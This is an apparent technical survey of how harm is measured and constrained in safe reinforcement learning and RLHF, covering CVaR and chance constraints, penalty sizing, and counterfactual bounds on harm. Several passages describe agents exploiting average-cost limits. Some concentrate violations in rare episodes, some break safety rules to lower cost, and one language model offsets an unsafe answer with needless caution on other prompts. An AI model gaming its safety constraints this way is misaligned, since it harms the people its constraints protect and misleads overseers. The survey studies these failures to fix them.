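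A cap on the harm value can provide the same guarantee. The worst 5% of cases can't contain more harm than there is in total, so CVaR at 5% is at most 20 times the harm value. A harm value of 0.5 or less therefore ensures a CVaR of 10 or less. But such a cap also rules out widespread mild losses. It would forbid action C, which takes one point from everyone and has a CVaR of only 1.

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proves that a robot controller that meets a CVaR constraint also meets a chance constraint. The safety margin is positive when the robot stays safe and negative when it breaks a limit. The controller must keep the average margin in the worst 5% of cases at or above zero, which ensures at least a 95% probability of staying safe.

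Their limit is looser than a limit of zero on the CVaR of the shortfall, because safe cases can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the robot breaks a safety limit by 40 units in 1% of cases and stays within it by at least 10 units in the rest. The worst 5% of cases then includes four safe cases for each unsafe one, and the average is at most zero, so the controller accepts the plan. The CVaR of the shortfall, which counts safe cases as zero, would be 8.

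Enwerem and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation where a robot arm puts a box into a narrow slot on a shelf. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. At each step, the controller simulates 64 possible movements, each with 16 possible slot positions. With the CVaR limit set to the worst 5%, it scores the safety of each movement by the single worst of its 16 simulations.

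| | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 5% | Chance-constrained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful placements | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with outside contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This result isn't clear evidence that CVaR is better than a chance constraint. Enwerem and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR. The comparison controller uses only a single best estimate of the slot's position, whereas the CVaR controller considers the whole range of possible positions. Any advantage could therefore come simply from taking the uncertainty into account. The comparison controller's rule is also much cruder than a real chance constraint, because it never calculates a probability. It only checks that the movement would be safe, within a small tolerance, if the slot were at its average estimated position.

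The comparison controller also avoided outside contact in every trial, so the difference is in how often each controller finished the task. Comparing the three CVaR settings is fairer because they use the same controller, but Enwerem and colleagues changed the CVaR level for performance along with the one for safety. Each setting had 11 trials, so the rise from 55% to 82% is three more successes. A success rate of exactly 50% is impossible with 11 trials, so the comparison controller may have had a different number. A convincing test would give both controllers the same 16 simulated positions, with one limiting the share of unsafe simulations and the other limiting the average in the tail.

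### Costs in the worst tenth of episodes

Standard methods in constrained reinforcement learning limit the average cost per episode (one complete attempt at a task). Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, examined how costs vary between episodes under these methods. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs, which gives the CVaR for the worst 10%.

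In three tasks where a robot moves towards a goal among hazards, five standard algorithms had average costs in their worst tenth of episodes of between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. The exception was constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update to changes that should keep the average cost within its limit. In one task its average cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best-performing algorithms.

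A clearer example comes from a fourth task, in which the robot pushes a box. One agent's cost averaged 20 over all episodes and 204 over the worst tenth. The worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so, allowing for rounding, practically all the cost came from one episode in ten. This agent would satisfy a limit on the average cost, and also a rule that nine episodes in ten must stay within budget.

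Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on two tasks with many hazards:

- The agent learns to predict which states still allow it to stay safe, and puts safety before reward in the others.
- The agent keeps track of how much of its budget is left, and gets a penalty instead of a reward once it has overspent.
- The penalty weight rises and falls with the cost of the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
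- The agent predicts the whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the penalty is based on the worst part of that distribution.

None of the constraints that Tetteh and Fleming tested worked. On the simpler task, returns fell towards zero as the penalties increased, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. On the other task, both kinds of constraint produced returns close to zero and worst-tenth costs of 200 to 420. Tetteh and Fleming trained each of the 38 configurations only once, but the failures were consistent.

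Results were much better in locomotion tasks, where a simulated animal or walker has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's agent, OQ-SAC, penalises the worst quarter of its predicted costs and explores by trying actions that might turn out better than expected. It kept the worst-tenth cost within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. In a task with a two-legged "half-cheetah", it earned a return of 2,868 with zero cost. A standard algorithm that limits average cost earned 3,255 but had a worst-tenth cost of 597.

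Measuring the tail contributed little to this success. On the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on average predicted cost, the agent was still safe in every run and earned slightly higher returns. Standard algorithms could also become safe when trained with an average-cost limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although Tetteh and Fleming tried each setting only once. By the argument in the previous section, an average cost of 2.5 would guarantee a worst-tenth cost of at most 25. In these tasks, a strict enough limit on average cost can evidently control the tail as well.

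### Why stricter limits can fail

One possible reason for the failures is that cautious agents don't explore enough. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route has a higher reward and a lower cost on average, but a small chance of meeting a guard, which brings a cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that ignores tail risk takes the short route. An agent using an existing method that limits CVaR never reached the goal, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long route. Their agent, which explores places where its estimates are uncertain, found the long route.

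Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. OQ-SAC, an adaptation of McCarthy and colleagues' method, still failed on all four navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming gave it. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalising them also discourages the robot from doing its task. Safe episodes with high returns were common in the locomotion tasks but rare or absent in navigation. A penalty can make such episodes more frequent only if they are possible and the agent can find the behaviour that produces them.

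To explore this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, with a single training run for each.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes over budget | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 |

The tail generally got worse with more hazards. The run with two hazards was an exception, but with single runs we can't tell whether that was chance. The table is more useful for comparing the measures. Almost the same share of episodes exceeded the budget with 4 hazards as with 16, but the worst tenth had nearly five times the cost with 16. Counting the episodes that went over budget would rank the agent with two hazards as the safest of the five, though its worst episodes had higher costs than those of the agents with one or four.

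Hou and colleagues' method, BCPPO, trains five networks to predict the cost of each action and penalises actions on which they disagree, since disagreement often means that the agent has little experience of similar situations. In a test that removed part of the training data, the networks disagreed more about the missing part. But if the agent has plenty of experience of an action that is occasionally disastrous, all five networks may agree on its average cost. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement doesn't measure the probability of a tail event.

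One experiment compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, training each method five times on each task. Of the 175 resulting policies, 18 had an average cost within budget but a CVaR above it. The CVaR here covers the worst 5% of 20 episodes, which is the single worst episode. A policy that usually stays slightly below the budget could easily exceed it in one of 20 episodes, so the 18 cases don't necessarily involve severe costs.

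BCPPO did at least as well as the other method on both average return and CVaR in 13 of 30 comparisons. In the remaining 17, it was better on one but worse on the other. In a running task with a one-legged "hopper", for example, its CVaR was 0.013, compared with 0.099 for a standard method, but its return was 773, compared with 3,498. The disagreement penalty also switches off whenever the penalty weight on average cost falls to zero, as it can when the average is within budget. Nothing in BCPPO then discourages the kind of policy seen in those 18 cases.

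### What a large cost means

A high CVaR in these experiments doesn't necessarily mean that anything severe happened. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, the cost at each step is the number of types of safety violation in that step. In the locomotion tasks, it is 1 if the robot exceeds the speed limit by any amount and 0 otherwise. An episode with a cost of 200 therefore has many violations. A robot that brushes the edge of a hazard for 200 steps gets that cost, while one that hits something once at full speed may get a cost of 1.

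In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that total cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode's length. In their illustration, two paths through a forbidden area have similar total costs, but one includes eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three.

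The two measures can rank the safety of algorithms differently. In one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, an algorithm finished training with an average cost of 3.3, compared with 7.0 and 9.4 for two others. But during the first third of training, it had the longest unbroken violations of the three, at 62% of an episode compared with 49% and 46%. These figures come from different stages of training, so part of the difference may reflect how the algorithm improved as it learned. A long violation is often worse than a short one, but its length doesn't measure how much damage it does.

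A cost of 0 or 1 per step resembles a harm rate, and the CVaR of the total cost describes how often violations occur in the worst episodes. Results on tasks with such costs can't show whether an agent avoids catastrophic errors in favour of small ones, because both incur the same cost. Testing that requires costs that reflect severity, such as the collision energy in Vaskov and colleagues' truck task or the depth of violation in Enwerem and colleagues' safety margin. Hou and colleagues replaced the usual costs with a small cost for large movements and an occasional fixed spike, but describe this as a stress test, not a model of physical danger.

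## Adding up harm over steps, episodes and prompts

Most agents make many decisions, so a designer has to combine the harm from all of them. Adding up the expected size of the harm at each step gives the expected total harm. Adding up the probability of harm at each step gives the expected number of harmful steps, which can be very different from the probability that an episode contains any harm.

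### From steps to episodes

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a 1% probability of harm. The probabilities add up to 1, but the share of episodes with any harm depends on how the harmful steps are spread across episodes.

| Pattern of harm | Episodes with any harm | Harmful steps in each of those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same episodes | 1% | 100 |
| Independent at each step | 63% | 1.6 on average |
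| Never twice in one episode | 100% | 1 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. Penalising the sum of the step probabilities gives the agent the same penalty in all three rows, although the number of people harmed could differ by a factor of 100.

Li and colleagues' algorithm subtracts β times the harm rate at every step, so it penalises the expected number of harmful steps. Without discounting, a patient whom the treatment harms in ten months counts ten times. With their discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total for the 100 steps above is only 0.1, because later steps count for little.

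Limits on expected cost have the same weakness, as the navigation tasks in the previous section showed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent tries during training meets the limit on average, but the guarantee doesn't cover individual episodes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem by turning the remaining budget into a cost limit for the next action. For example, a robot with 6 units left and three steps to go might reject any action that costs more than 2.

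A limit on the sum provides some protection, because the probability of any harm in an episode can't exceed the sum of the step probabilities. Keeping the sum at or below 0.05 ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain harm. But if harmful steps tend to occur together, this limit is much stricter than it needs to be.

### Charging once for an unsafe state

If an episode ends at the first unsafe state, it contains at most one, so the expected number of unsafe states equals the probability of reaching one. Without discounting, a fixed penalty for entering an unsafe state then reduces the agent's expected return by the penalty times the probability of harm. This is a harm-rate penalty in which each case is a whole episode and the baseline always stays safe.

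In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out how large the penalty must be when every action has only one possible result. They also count a state as unsafe if a violation has become unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that the violation follows within H steps, after which the agent receives a penalty c at every step forever.

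Let rewards range from r_min to r_max, and let γ be the discount factor. An unsafe action brings at most r_max for H steps and then −c forever, for a total of

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action lets the agent stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

c > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

The table applies this formula to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99. The last column converts the repeated penalty into a single penalty on entering the unsafe state.

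| Steps until the violation (H) | Smallest charge per step | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The charge grows with the delay because the agent collects rewards in the meantime and discounts the violation more heavily.

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. On four simulated robot tasks, it earned similar or better returns than several existing safe methods, with far fewer violations. Raising the penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

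The penalty is harder to set when outcomes are random. Suppose one action has a 5% probability of leading to an unsafe state and another has a 5.1% probability but earns 1 point more. The penalty must exceed 1,000 points before the agent prefers the safer action. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, but as written it doesn't produce a usable penalty. It covers actions with at least probability p of leading to a violation and at least probability q of doing so within H steps. A positive penalty works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but the paper also notes that q can't exceed p, so this condition can't be met.

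Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with this problem by including the gap between probabilities in their formula. They define an environment's controllability, k, as the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of ending safely, measured from the starting state where the switch matters most. Its diameter, D, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually finishes. They prove that the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the reward for such an ending is below both r_min and

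−(r_max − r_min) × D / k.

Two policies can differ by at most (r_max − r_min) × D in the rewards they collect along the way, while the riskier one's probability of incurring the penalty is higher by at least k. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter D of 20 and a controllability k of 0.05, the penalty therefore has to exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400. If controllability were 1, a penalty just above 20 would be enough.

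Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is wrong. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit, in a task where rewards otherwise range from 0 to 1. The formula gives a threshold of −1, but the agent still takes the safe exit if the unsafe one has a penalty of only 0.5.

If the penalty is too small, the agent can prefer an unsafe state to the goal. In one example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Unless the penalty for the unsafe state is above 2, the agent heads there to finish sooner.

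Calculating D and k exactly would require knowing how every policy performs. The algorithm instead sets the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far, which amounts to assuming that k is 1. In a navigation task where any collision ended the episode, an agent trained this way failed much less often than agents trained with three standard methods, but earned lower returns.

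With penalties this large, the agent will give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk. The penalties also treat all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty to the severity. The penalty would then depend on the size of the harm, as the harm value does.

### Limiting the share of unsafe episodes

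In many tasks an agent can enter an unsafe state and carry on. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the whole episode directly:

P(every state in the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

The more common approach limits unsafe steps instead. If an episode has N steps, requiring the average share of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/N keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below δ. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the limit on episodes, but not the other way round. For example, suppose that N is 100, δ is 5% and every failed episode has 20 unsafe steps. The episode limit allows 5% of episodes to fail, while the step limit allows only 0.25%.

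The best return under the episode limit is therefore at least as high as under the step limit. Chen and colleagues prove that it is higher by at most λδ(N − 1)/N, where λ measures how much return the agent gains when the designer relaxes the step limit. This difference is small if staying safe reduces return only slightly. If the first violation ends the episode, the two limits are the same.

To train an agent under the episode limit, Chen and colleagues derive a policy gradient, which is a formula for adjusting the policy's parameters to increase some expected quantity. For the probability of a safe episode, the gradient is

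E[G × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and G is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe episode, the algorithm makes every action in it more likely. After an unsafe one, this part of the update is zero. Early in training, when few episodes are safe, the agent learns very little about safety.

A second version of the gradient replaces G at each step with two factors: whether the episode has been safe so far, and the estimated probability that it will stay safe. An episode that fails at step 80 can then still provide information about the earlier actions. Chen and colleagues prove that this makes the multipliers less variable, but they present the benefit for the full gradient only as an intuition.

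Their algorithm adjusts the penalty weight after every episode. With a 95% safety target and the step size from one of their experiments, the weight rises by 0.0019 after an unsafe episode and falls by 0.0001 after a safe one, so the changes balance when one episode in 20 is unsafe. The safety guarantee covers the average over all policies during training, so it doesn't ensure that the final policy is safe.

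Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in two robot navigation tasks and a lunar-landing game where the spacecraft must never exceed a set speed. The last column uses the second version of the gradient.

| Task and measure | No limit | Limit on unsafe steps | Limit on unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot, safety | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
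| Point robot, return | 14.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Car robot, safety | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Car robot, return | 17.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

The first version of the gradient reached 93.3% on the lunar lander, so only the second met the 95% target there.

The episode limit did better than the step limit in every comparison, but training may be the reason. A policy that met the theorem's step limit would be safe in at least 95% of episodes. The lander was safe in only 89%, so either training failed to reach that limit or the experiment used a looser one. For the car, the step limit's safety score has a mean of 89.4% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is close to the maximum possible with that mean. The step limit probably worked well in most runs and failed almost completely in a few.

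### What an episode limit leaves out

Like the delivery robot's single fixed penalty, an episode limit doesn't count any violation after the first. It can also give the agent an incentive to cause one. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that a controller may break a safety rule in some trajectories because doing so lowers its running cost. The paper proposes minimising only the cost of safe trajectories, which removes the benefit of low-cost unsafe ones. The table shows average costs over 1,000 simulations, with both controllers computed from a known model of the environment.

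| Environment | Standard, unsafe | Standard, safe | Revised, unsafe | Revised, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |

Under the standard limit, an unsafe trajectory in the first environment has about one-seventeenth the cost of a safe one. The averages imply that about 42% of trajectories there were unsafe, so the controller could exploit a limit that allowed many unsafe trajectories. With the revised controller, unsafe trajectories have a much higher cost and safe ones a slightly lower cost. A version trained by reinforcement learning did less well, and its safe trajectories had a higher cost than the standard controller's in two of these three environments.

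Limits on whole episodes also require the agent to remember what has happened. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that total cost exceeds a budget, and lets the policy depend on information about the trajectory so far as well as on the current state. If the budget is 10, an agent that has used 9 may need to act differently from one in the same state that has used 1.

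### Training a humanoid robot and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. Their method builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO computes a change to the policy. The method keeps this change if the estimated increase in safety cost is small relative to the remaining safety margin, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest change that meets this condition. If the current policy is unsafe, the change has to reduce the cost.

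In theory, a policy that starts out safe will, with high probability, stay close to the limit throughout training. How close it stays depends on the bias in the estimates and the number of simulated episodes. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of episodes.

The theory covers limits on the probability of an unsafe episode, but the robots learned from a cumulative cost. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/N to this cost and each safe step subtracts δ/N. If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of an unsafe episode is also at most δ.

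Mestres and colleagues also note that the two limits aren't equivalent. A robot can meet the limit on episodes and still break the cumulative one, as in the earlier example of failed episodes with 20 unsafe steps each.

Discounting weakens the proof considerably. For the humanoid, whose episodes last 500 steps, with δ = 10% and γ = 0.99, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 299% on the probability of an unsafe episode, which is no limit. The bound is this loose because a violation at the last step counts less than 1% as much as one at the first. Mestres and colleagues describe a correction, but here it would make the cumulative limit about 30 times stricter. They say that their robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

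They chose the cumulative cost because training directly on the probability of a safe episode tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They also reduced the credit for safe steps near the boundary, which encouraged the robot to stay away from it. Chen and colleagues' direct gradient worked in simpler tasks, so the better choice may depend on how often an untrained agent completes a safe episode.

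The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with limits on its height. Walking also had limits on tilt and balance. In simulation, the humanoid broke these limits much less often than robots trained with ordinary PPO. In the squatting task, the method was also safer than two standard constrained methods. PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, but the right penalty weight varied greatly between tasks. The drone had to reach changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

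Both robots used their policies without further training on the hardware. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed within its arena, and they show the humanoid crawling and squatting within its limits. They don't give the number of hardware trials or failures, so these results show that the policies can work on real robots but give little evidence of how often they fail.

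### Short-term losses and long-term gains

A step-by-step comparison with the baseline can miss the later effects of an agent's actions. Suppose a patient can start with medication (the baseline), surgery or a strong painkiller, and takes medication from the second month onwards in every case.

| First treatment | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total | Shortfall in month 1 | Shortfall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
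| Medication | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgery | 3 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Painkiller | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Because Li and colleagues' method compares only immediate outcomes, it would count surgery as harmful, even though the patient ends up better off. It would count the painkiller as harmless, because the patient does well in the first month and takes the baseline treatment after that.

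The agent still considers later outcomes when it maximises its return. With a harm-rate penalty, it chooses surgery over medication if β is below 3, and it never chooses the painkiller over medication. But the penalty itself wrongly discourages surgery. The more weight the designer puts on harm, the less readily the agent accepts a temporary loss for a lasting gain.

A long-run comparison would define the shortfall as

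max(0, total outcome under the baseline − total outcome under the agent's choice).

The designer would first have to choose a baseline future. The patient could receive the baseline treatment once and then follow the agent's policy, or follow the baseline policy throughout. The measured harm can differ between these two baselines if surgery helps only when the right treatment follows it.

The designer would also need to know how the same patient would fare in both futures. Once the first treatments differ, later symptoms, test results and treatments may differ too. The comparison depends on all of these, so an assumption about how two outcomes are related in one month is no longer enough.

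The learning algorithm would also have to change. Li and colleagues can subtract the penalty from the records before training because it depends only on the current state and action. Long-run harm also depends on the agent's later decisions, which change as it learns. The total shortfall is also not the sum of monthly shortfalls, because a gain in one month can make up for a loss in another. The agent would therefore need to track how far it was ahead of or behind the baseline future.

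A simulator makes it easier to compare futures. Vaskov and colleagues' vehicle method compares them only by their worst moments, so it doesn't address whether a later benefit can make up for an earlier loss.

### Averages over prompts

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is an answer. A model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time might have a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt, or might always do so on 1% of prompts. In the first case, a user who submits the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, if the answers are independent. In the second, the user gets an unsafe answer every time if the prompt is among that 1%, and never otherwise.

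Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness.

The cost model learns from judgements about which of two answers is more harmful and whether each answer is safe. The comparisons determine how far apart the two costs should be, while the safety labels push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Training then maximises the language model's average reward subject to a limit on its average cost, using a penalty weight that adjusts during training.

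Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset unsafe ones. The table shows invented costs for two models on four prompts. The average excess counts every negative cost as zero.

| | Costs on the four prompts | Average cost | Unsafe answers | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −3, −3, −3, 8 | −0.25 | 25% | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.375 |

Model 1 meets a limit of zero on the average cost, but model 2 does not. Model 1 could even offset its very unsafe answer by being needlessly cautious on the other three prompts.

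Peng and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" and propose Rectified Policy Optimization to prevent it. Their method penalises only the positive part of the cost on each prompt, so a very cautious answer to one prompt can't make up for an unsafe answer to another. In the table, this is the average excess, the harm value with a baseline cost of zero. Model 2 is safer by this measure, but model 1 is safer if we count unsafe answers.

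As with Vaskov and colleagues' vehicles, the two measures are equivalent only when the limit is zero. When some unsafe answers remain, the excess puts more weight on those with high costs.

But a high cost doesn't necessarily mean severe harm. If Safe RLHF's cost model were trained only on the safe-or-unsafe labels, a cost of 1 would mean a 73% predicted probability that people call the answer unsafe, and a cost of 4 would mean 98%. In the comparisons, a larger gap in cost likewise means greater confidence about which answer is worse. An answer that everyone recognises as mildly rude could therefore have a higher cost than a dangerous one whose harm is hard to spot. Penalising the size of the cost protects people from severe harm only if the cost model has learned to measure severity.

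## What data can and cannot reveal about each

To penalise an agent for harm, a designer has to estimate how much harm each action does. The harm rate and the harm value both compare two potential outcomes in the same case, but records contain only one of them. Neither randomising who gets which action nor collecting more data solves this problem.

### Why a perfect trial isn't enough

Suppose a very large trial randomly assigns patients to treatment or no treatment, and finds that 50% recover without treatment and 80% with it. Each column of the table describes a population that would give exactly these results.

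| Type of patient | No harm | Some harm | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Recovers only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Recovers only if untreated (harmed) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Recovers neither way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The first two columns describe treatments 1 and 2 from Richens and colleagues' example, so we couldn't distinguish the two treatments by comparing each with no treatment.

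To find the limits in general, let p₀ be the recovery rate under the baseline and p₁ the recovery rate under the action. Harmed patients recover under the baseline and don't recover under the action, so their share can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. The difference p₀ − p₁ equals the share harmed minus the share helped, so the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁. Therefore

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

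In the trial, the harm rate lies between 0 and 20%. The harm value has the same limits if recovery scores 1 and failure scores 0.

Kallus proves in *What's the Harm?* that these are the tightest limits such data allow. The gap between them equals the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁, so it is zero only if the outcome is certain under one of the two actions. Untreated rabies, for example, is almost always fatal, so a rabies treatment can kill almost nobody who would have lived without it.

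Measures of the worst cases have the same problem. Kallus shows that when outcomes are either good or bad, the average effect on the worst-affected patients depends only on the harm rate and the overall average effect. In the trial above, the treatment might prevent recovery in none of the worst-affected fifth of patients or in all of them.

### Narrowing the range with patients' features

The limits are often tighter within groups of similar patients. Suppose the trial had equal numbers of younger and older patients, with the following results.

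| Group | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 95% | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Older | 5% | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 17.5% |

The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but the harm rate now has to be between 12.5% and 17.5%.

A simulation by Kallus shows how informative the features have to be to narrow down the harm rate. If they carry no information about anyone's outcome, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. By the simulation's formulas, the range is 12% to 38% if the features predict each outcome correctly 73% of the time, and 23% to 27% if they do so 95% of the time. With perfect prediction, the only possible value is 25%.

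Real features are usually less helpful, but they can still reveal harm. Kallus also analysed a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. Without the participants' features, the data were consistent with nobody being harmed by moving everyone from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, or from private to public counselling. With the features, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero for all three changes, even after allowing for sampling error. Moving everyone from private to public counselling must therefore leave jobless some people who would otherwise have found work, although it slightly raises average employment.

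The lower limit rises above zero, proving harm, only if some identifiable group does worse on average than under the baseline, which Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm. An agent that knows the same features and maximises the average outcome would already leave those groups on the baseline. The lower limit is therefore always zero for such an agent, and the data can never prove that its policy harms anyone. A harm penalty can change this agent's choices only if the designer adds an assumption about the joint distribution or penalises harm that might not exist.

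### When outcomes have many levels

With graded outcomes, the two measures have different limits. Suppose that outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 under the baseline and 1 under the action. A trial can establish these distributions but not the correlation ρ between a patient's two potential outcomes. If the outcomes are also jointly normal, the formulas from Li and colleagues give the following results.

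| ρ | Harm rate | Harm value | Mean harm when harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.3 |

For the harm value, the first and last rows are the true limits, whatever the joint distribution. Suppose two patients score 4 and 10 under the baseline, and the action produces scores of 5 and 9. If the patients keep their order, one gains 1 point and the other loses 1, so the total loss is 1. If the order reverses, the stronger patient falls from 10 to 5, and the total loss is 5. For any pair, the total loss is at least as large when the order reverses as when it is kept. The harm value is therefore lowest when patients have the same ranking under both actions and highest when the ranking is reversed. For normal outcomes, these are the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.

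The harm rate doesn't work this way, because it can be higher when many people lose a little than when a few lose a lot. Any cut-off score gives an upper limit on it. Anyone the action harms must score below the cut-off under the action or above it under the baseline, so the harm rate can't exceed the sum of those two shares. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the lowest sum here, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Statisticians call the best limits of this kind the Makarov bounds. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces them to a 1982 proof about sums of random variables, and *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) shows that they reduce to Kallus's limits when outcomes are only good or bad.

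The harm rate can be as high as 0.62 even though the action raises the average outcome by one standard deviation. This happens if the 62% of patients with the best baseline outcomes each lose a little, 0.24 points on average, while the other 38% gain about 3 points. The harm value is then only 0.15, which is lower than it would be if patients' outcomes with and without the action were independent.

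Assuming joint normality rules out this possibility, because no value of ρ gives a harm rate above 0.31. When the two outcomes are each normally distributed with equal spreads and the action is better on average, the true upper limit on the harm rate is exactly twice the highest rate that joint normality allows. If the two actions produce identical distributions of outcomes, the harm rate could be anything from zero to almost 100%.

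Counting only losses above a margin can change which arrangement is worst. In the example, up to 32% of patients could lose more than 1 point, but only about 2% lose that much in the arrangement that harms 62% of patients. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single joint distribution reaches the Makarov bounds at every value, so a designer who uses the upper limit at several margins guards against a combination that can't occur.

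The average loss beyond a margin doesn't have this problem, because reversing the ranking is the worst case at every margin. This follows from a result in *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020). Reversing the ranking also gives the highest CVaR of the shortfall, so in the example the average shortfall in the worst 5% of cases lies between 0 and 3.1.

### Assuming a correlation

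Li and colleagues deal with the missing information by assuming a copula, a formula for how patients' rankings under the two actions are related. They use a Gaussian copula, whose only unknown is ρ. Their formulas for the two harm measures also require the outcomes under each action to be normally distributed, which a designer can check.

They recommend trying a plausible range of values for ρ, but their HIV study included no negative values, for which harm is greatest.

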